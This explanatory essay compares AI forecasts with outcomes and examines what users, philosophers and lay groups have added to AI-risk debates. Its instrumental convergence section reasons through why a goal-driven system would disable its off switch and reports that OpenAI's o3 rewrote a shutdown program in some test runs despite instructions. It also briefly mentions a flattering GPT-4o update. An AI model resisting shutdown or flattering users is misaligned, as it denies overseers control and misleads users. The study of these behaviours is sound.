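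In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares many of these forecasts with what happened. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, ranks superforecasters and the public as the furthest off and AI experts as somewhat closer. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. This counts against the view that their predictions were just marketing. But Todd chose which of their statements to count, and a chief executive's remark in an interview is harder to score than a number in a survey.

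People who follow AI closely did well on tests and less well on everything else in a survey of 421 forecasters, most of them recruited through X and a newsletter about AI. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes:

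| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

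Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how much its models could contribute to various kinds of catastrophe. OpenAI dropped one category, persuasion, during the year, so only three of the forecasts can be scored. The median forecast probability of an increase was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, and OpenAI's ratings depend on its policies as well as its models. But hardly any other forecasts about AI's dangers have been tested, and this group did not show the same skill here as it did in forecasting test scores.

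Other forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it did. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI forecaster who testified to the Senate, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario was still much closer than the researchers' forecast that a major mathematical result would not come until 2054.

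### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The XPT's organisers hoped that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would together produce estimates of existential risk that both groups could accept. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the two groups failed to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that, after months of argument, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

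Some participants later blamed the format. By the time the two groups met, they had been working for months and were tired, and posting in the joint discussions was optional. One participant had wanted to set up calls because written threads were poorly suited to exploring such complicated disagreements. Another suspected that working in separate teams first had made people stubborn. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

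Experts and superforecasters differed by almost the same ratio on nuclear war as on AI. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Knowledge of machine learning can't explain why the nuclear experts were more worried.

The researchers compared each participant's score on the 38 resolved questions with that person's estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so a participant's accuracy up to 2025 was almost no guide to whether they thought extinction likely. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

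The near-zero correlation doesn't show that the 3% and 0.38% estimates are equally good, because it could also arise from an overall score that mixes different skills. A habit of expecting little to change would have helped people on questions about unlikely disasters and hurt them on questions about AI. If we score only the AI questions, the more worried group did better, but there are only four such questions and they all depend on the same surprise.

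Extinction forecasts are also nearly impossible to score directly. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 3% will get a Brier score of 0.0009 and one of 0.38% will get 0.00001, a trivial difference. We could tell the two apart if there were 100 separate dangers of the same size. At 3% each, the chance of at least one happening would be 95%, and at 0.38%, only 32%. But we can observe only one outcome for AI, and if it is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledged before the XPT began that slow feedback makes tournaments a poor fit for the subject.

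Forecasting how fast AI improves is also a different skill from forecasting how it will affect the world. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed about growth and employment mainly because they had different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. If the same is true of forecasts about extinction, an excellent record of predicting AI's test scores would settle only the smaller part of the disagreement.

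Kokotajlo's own record supports the same conclusion. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the forecast's technical predictions, such as chatbots developing into agents, were mostly accurate, while most of its predictions about politics and culture were wrong. People can often forecast AI's abilities by extending a line on a graph, but Nardo thinks this method either can't be applied to political change or gives the wrong answer about it.

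The next group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Others will show which group better predicted public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons, which are closer to the dangers the tournament was about.

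## What have people outside the field added to the debate?

Users have described effects of chatbots that laboratory tests missed, and philosophers have supplied arguments that researchers later tested. People who live with a technology have also known things about it that its makers didn't. But outsiders have made confident mistakes and claims that nobody could check. Experts have forecast the speed of AI progress better than most outsiders, though forecasts are only part of a debate about risk.

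### Therapy and companionship on r/ChatGPT

Dai and colleagues analysed 137,154 posts from three years of r/ChatGPT, the longest record of what ChatGPT users report. They used software to find topics instead of choosing them in advance. The software turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a program called a sparse autoencoder learned 128 recurring features, describing each post with up to four of them. A language model then named each feature from examples and determined, by a majority of three votes, which posts fitted the name. The researchers set aside 42 features that were too general, too rare or off the subject, such as image generation, and tracked the other 86.

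| Posts about | January 2023 | November 2025, or an earlier peak |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Ethics, law and copyright | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Social effects, risks and controversies | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Societal collapse and existential threats | 1.9% | 1.3% (April 2025) |
| Privacy | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025) |

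Dai and colleagues think people post about what seems new to them, so speculation about future AI faded as ChatGPT became an everyday product. Some of that speculation may have moved to r/singularity, which grew greatly in 2024. The share of posts on social effects and risks barely changed, so users were still discussing harm. The fall in posts on existential threats is small enough to be due to chance, given how many topics the researchers tested.

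To find out when each trend changed, the researchers fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. The lines for therapy and attachment both turned upwards on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The nearest other dates on the list were in January and July, so a rise that began in April, when ChatGPT gained a memory of past conversations, would probably also have appeared as a bend in May. Dai and colleagues mention the memory feature and don't claim to have shown that GPT-4o caused the rise.

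Mostly different people wrote about therapy and companionship. The researchers found 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, but only 364 about both. In a fifth of the posts about therapy alone, the writer described how ChatGPT had helped them, so these posts show how people use the product and are not always reports of harm. People who wrote about companionship were more likely to say that the chatbot seemed conscious and to complain that it had recently got worse.

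### Could a monitor have caught it sooner?

Dai and colleagues also built a monitoring system, PuLSE, that checks new posts every day and raises an alert when a topic grows. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets each day that the topic's share of posts will be above a threshold, which is 5% higher than the topic's past average:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (today's share − threshold))

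The stake, λ, is between 0 and 1 and tends to rise after winning bets. If the topic hasn't really grown, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $10 is at most 10%. The monitor therefore treats $10 as a sign of real growth. To watch three topics with the same overall chance of a false alarm, it requires $30 on any one of them.

This protection against false alarms makes the monitor slow. If the threshold is 2% and the topic makes up 3% of posts every day, the gambler's wealth grows by at most 1% a day and takes at least 232 days to reach $10.

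When the researchers fed PuLSE the old posts in order, it raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024 when tracking three topics, and in mid-December when tracking 64. They point out that this was months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect. This slightly overstates the monitor's lead because, as they note in an appendix, OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o already had a section on emotional reliance. They also cite a *Washington Post* article on chatbot therapy from 25 October, four days before the alert. The alert would still have added evidence of a sustained rise when most press coverage consisted of personal stories, and it would have come six months before OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o extremely flattering.

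The researchers designed the monitor after they knew what had happened, and they chose therapy as the topic to watch. The result depended heavily on how well the software had learned that topic. With the topics it had learned by March 2023, which already included therapy, the monitor never raised an alert. With those from September 2023, one of its first alerts would have been about gratitude towards ChatGPT, which a safety team could easily have mistaken for good news.

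Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, white and educated, so if chatbots mostly harmed older people living alone, r/ChatGPT would be a poor place to look for evidence of it.

### Forums about harm from AI

Other users go to forums dedicated to discussing harm. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers and used language models to give each post a main theme. The largest group, 38.6% of posts, was about people's difficulty controlling their own use, including addiction, relapse and attempts to recover. Posts on alignment, existential risk and AI agents made up 12.3%.

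These percentages are weak evidence of how common each problem is. A forum called r/ChatbotAddiction will contain a lot of posts about addiction, so the percentages depend on how many posts came from each forum. The counts behind them also add up to 1,185 posts, fewer than half of those collected, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The individual accounts are more useful because they describe how a harm develops. One person had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with a single chatbot and felt pushed away when an update changed its behaviour. Another lost confidence after handing in AI-written work that contained invented facts. Someone else was "genuinely terrified" after listening to experts on AI risk and panicked about dying young. In that case the harm came from the debate about existential risk rather than a chatbot, and campaigners who want to reach as many people as possible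 should probably count it as a downside.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether chatbots cause distress, worsen it or attract people who are already distressed. More accounts of the same kind wouldn't settle this. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and one in 5,000 has a breakdown each year for reasons unrelated to AI. That is 100,000 breakdowns a year. If a tenth of those people had been confiding in the chatbot, 10,000 could truthfully report that they had a breakdown after weeks of talking to it, even if it had no effect on anyone.

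Researchers need a comparison group to separate the chatbot's effect from coincidence. In March 2025, OpenAI published a four-week randomised trial on how a chatbot's design affects users' emotions. Such a trial can test a suspicion that users have raised in their posts, although four weeks is short for a harm that may take a year to develop.

### Where the idea of instrumental convergence came from

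Some outsiders contributed an argument rather than an experience. Instrumental convergence, the idea that very different AI systems would share some sub-goals, has two main sources. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources, unless its designers carefully designed it not to. Bostrom named the idea in 2012 and made it central to *Superintelligence*. Omohundro had done machine learning research earlier, so only Bostrom is clearly an outsider, but neither reached the conclusion by training a model.

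Suppose a system's only goal is to finish a task, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off first. If it leaves the off switch alone, it finishes 90% of the time. If it disables the switch, nobody can stop it, but there is a 2% chance that the attempt damages something it needs, so it finishes 98% of the time. It therefore does better by disabling the switch, whatever the task is.

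The conclusion changes if the system also has a penalty for disabling the switch. If finishing the task is worth 1 to the system and the penalty is more than 0.08, it will leave the switch in place. So the argument shows what a system will do if its designers forget the penalty or set it too low, but it can't show how often training produces such a system.

Researchers have since examined both parts of the question. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of simplified environments, most goals make it optimal for a system to keep its options open, which usually means staying switched on. But the theorem describes a perfect optimiser, which training may not produce. In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sometimes rewrote the shutdown program so that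 it could carry on. It did this in 7 of 100 runs even when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown, and much more often when they hadn't.

Omohundro and Bostrom predicted roughly this kind of resistance to shutdown, but it has other possible explanations. Developers reward models for getting past obstacles when they solve problems, so o3 may have treated the shutdown as one more obstacle. It had also learned from a lot of writing about machines that resist being shut down. In 93 of the 100 runs it did as it was told. The experiments show that the behaviour occurs and that instructions reduce it, but they don't test the much larger claim that a superintelligent system would take control from people.

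Still, researchers knew from the argument what to look for years before any model could have done it. The argument became a subject for experiments because its prediction, that a system would interfere with its off switch, was specific and practitioners could test it once their models were capable enough.

### Users who test algorithms

Users can also run simple tests. In September 2020, people on Twitter noticed that the site's automatic cropping of large photos seemed to select white faces over Black ones. They posted tall images with a white politician at one end and a Black politician at the other, swapped the positions, and watched which face appeared in the preview. Twitter replied that it had tested the system for racial bias before launch and found none.

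The company then tested it again on many more pairs of photos and published the results in May 2021. It found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women, and it stopped cropping most photos automatically. The users had found a real bias, but a much smaller one than the viral examples suggested. Nobody could have measured its size from a few dozen striking pictures, especially since people were more likely to share those that showed a bias.

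A similar complaint about the Apple Card turned out differently. In November 2019, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote that the card's algorithm had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported the same pattern. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In 2021 it announced that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised how the issuing bank had explained its decisions to customers.

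To outsiders, these two complaints looked equally convincing. Only someone with access to many more cases could tell them apart, and both times public pressure led someone to investigate. The users' main contribution was to suggest a test that the company or the regulator hadn't run.

### What the sheep farmers knew

People who work with a system every day may also know why an expert's test won't work. Collins and Evans used Cumbrian sheep farmers as an example of expertise without qualifications. Wynne's original study, *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, gives more detail on what the farmers got right.

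After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, scientists announced that the radioactive caesium falling on British hills would have no effect. Six weeks later the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and the scientists expected the ban to last three weeks. They had relied on studies of alkaline clay, which traps caesium, but the hills have acid peat, where plants take the caesium up again and sheep eat the plants. The government lifted the last controls on 1 June 2012, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*. The BBC's *Post-Chernobyl disaster sheep controls lifted on last UK farms* reported that the controls had by then still covered eight farms in Cumbria and 327 in Wales, down from 9,800 across the UK at the start.

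The farmers hadn't known about the soil chemistry either, but they did know how sheep behave. Scientists wanted to find out whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would keep the caesium out of the grass. They spread different amounts of bentonite on several plots and fenced in sheep on each one. The farmers warned that hill sheep were used to open land and would lose condition inside a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the experiment because of the problem the farmers had described.

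Wynne explains the conflict by arguing that both groups were defending their social identities. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review of a book that treats the case as a model, is sceptical of this explanation. The fencing mistake doesn't need such an elaborate theory, since the scientists could have avoided it by listening to people who kept sheep. The theory better explains why they didn't listen. Wynne argues that the scientists didn't recognise the farmers' knowledge as knowledge because the farmers had passed it on by word of mouth and never written it down.

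The scientists changed their minds when the experiment failed and caesium levels stayed high year after year, not because of anything the farmers said. The farmers had no way to make anyone act on their warning sooner.

### Patients who changed drug trials

AIDS activists in the United States had much more influence, as *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes. In the 1980s, researchers testing AIDS drugs wanted "clean" data, so they often excluded people who had taken other medicines or whose test results fell outside a set range. One activist, Terry Sutton, wanted to join the trial of a drug that might save his sight, but was ineligible because he had already tried another treatment for the same condition.

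Activists knew that some patients responded to these rules by lying to get into a trial, and that others secretly took extra medicines once they were in it. Strict rules meant to produce clean data were therefore making the data worse.

Suppose 60% of patients in a trial improve on a drug and 40% improve without it, a difference of 20 percentage points. If 30% of the comparison group secretly obtain the drug, 46% of that group will improve, and the difference shrinks to 14 points. The researchers would then need about twice as many patients to detect it. If they didn't know about the cheating, they could easily conclude that a useful drug was hardly worth taking.

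The activists first had to learn the researchers' language. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he didn't understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. A virologist said he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to researchers, but that Harrington later became a "very sophisticated important contributor".

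Medical researchers already disagreed about whether trials should use carefully selected patients or reflect the complications of ordinary medical practice. The activists took the second side and found allies among some statisticians. The activists could argue that admitting more women, drug users and people from ethnic minorities was both fairer and better science, because doctors would eventually prescribe the drugs to all of these groups.

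Finally, researchers needed the activists' cooperation because activists could influence whether patients joined a trial and followed its rules. Their protests, some with more than 1,000 people, also got officials' attention. The activists won broader entry criteria and permission for patients to take other medicines during some trials, and eventually gained voting seats on the government committees that oversaw AIDS drug research. *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of Epstein's book in Issues in Science and Technology, says these conflicts fundamentally changed how the US drug regulator works.

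Chatbot users have less power over AI companies than patients have over clinical trials, because a trial can't go ahead without patients, while a company can release a model without the agreement of any particular group of users. Many people complained strongly about the loss of GPT-4o in August 2025, but they had no seats on a committee and no experiment depended on them.

Becoming experts also changed the activists. Epstein reports that some leaders came to favour stricter trials once hopes of a quick cure had faded, while other activists accused them of losing touch with patients. Most of the leaders were white, middle-class, well-educated men. One activist later said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." The same doubt about representation applies to anyone who claims to speak for the public about AI, including campaigners who have spent years learning the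 language used in AI labs.

### Arguing about the question

Outsiders sometimes object to the question that experts are trying to answer. In Cumbria, scientists asked when caesium in the lambs would fall below the legal limit, and advised farmers to keep the animals on cleaner valley grass until it did. The farmers were asking how to get through the year. The advice made sense for the scientists' question, but it could have ruined a farm, because the valleys had so little grass that the extra lambs would soon strip it bare and leave too little for the next year's breeding.

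Wynne (2008) later complained that Collins and Evans, among others, had misunderstood his work, and asked whether such disputes are about expertise or about people's "concerns and meanings". A dispute about expertise calls for consulting whoever knows most about each part of the problem, while one about concerns also requires asking the people affected what they want to protect. The Cumbrian case seems to have involved both.

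The AIDS activists changed an ethical question in a similar way. Debates about medical trials had mostly been about protecting patients from risky drugs. Activists argued that dying people had a right to take the risk, and that a place in a trial was a benefit that researchers should share fairly.

ChatGPT users raise a similar question about how to measure a chatbot's effect on people. OpenAI's economists reported in September 2025 that only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or emotional problems, which makes emotional use look minor. But Dai and colleagues found 1,332 posts complaining about GPT-5 replacing GPT-4o, all from the week it happened in August 2025, and at least 406 of them (30%) involved emotional support or attachment.

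Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Someone may send a chatbot fifty messages about spreadsheets and one about a dead parent, and care far more about the one about the parent. The 30% also comes from the week when a company took away a model that people were attached to, so it is probably close to the highest possible figure. Some users felt strongly even though they accounted for only 1.9% of the total traffic. The reaction would have surprised a company that tracked only traffic, as it apparently surprised OpenAI.

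Some of the posts collected by Zhu and colleagues also broaden what counts as AI risk. One person described repeatedly trying to reach a human through an organisation's automated system, and feared a future at the mercy of "apathetic AI agents". A person who can't appeal to anyone has lost some control over their own life, and this is already happening.

The Cumbrian farmers doubted both the question the scientists were asking and the scientists' reliability. They considered whether predictions had come true, and whether the scientists admitted mistakes or sounded more certain than their measurements allowed. One farmer watched an official test sheep with a radiation counter. Thirteen or fourteen animals failed, but when the official tested them again, only three did. The farmer could see that the readings were less reliable than the public statements suggested.

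### Repetition and claims nobody could check

Repeating an argument takes up a forum's time, but repetition can be useful when people are reporting an experience. The 2,253 posts about therapy on r/ChatGPT came from 2,052 people, so most people posted only once. Each new report adds a little evidence, provided that the writers aren't copying one another. That became harder to assume after May 2025, when *Rolling Stone* published what Dai and colleagues believe was the first report of psychosis linked to ChatGPT. Someone who has read such a story may interpret their own bad month in the same way, so posts from before the story are better evidence than later ones.

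The farmers' claim about where the caesium came from was much harder to settle than their warning about fences. Many believed it came from the nearby nuclear plant at Sellafield, not from Chernobyl. The worst contamination formed a crescent close to the plant, and officials had been secretive about a serious fire there in 1957. One farmer said that the steam from the cooling towers seemed to hit the hills just where the radiation was highest.

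Scientists replied that the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 clearly pointed to Chernobyl. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio shows roughly how old the material is. It was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. The scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were right to doubt the scientists' simple answer, although they were wrong to blame Sellafield for all of the caesium.

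They tried to check by asking the government for measurements of the hilltops from before Chernobyl. Officials sent them a document containing only later data, then figures for the lowland coast. Some farmers concluded that the government was either hiding the hilltop measurements or had deliberately avoided taking any. Nothing could refute this theory, because the farmers would have treated it as evidence of a cover-up whether or not the measurements existed. But the request was sensible, because any hilltop measurements from before 1986 would have helped both sides work out how much of the caesium was new.

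Outsiders who worry about chatbots have a similar problem, because the companies hold the conversation records that could show what users were like before a new model arrived. Dai and colleagues suggest building platforms where people can report their experiences of AI, so that researchers don't have to search Reddit for them. Everyone on such a platform could answer the same questions and report when a problem began. But their reports couldn't show how often the same problem occurs among people who never use a chatbot.
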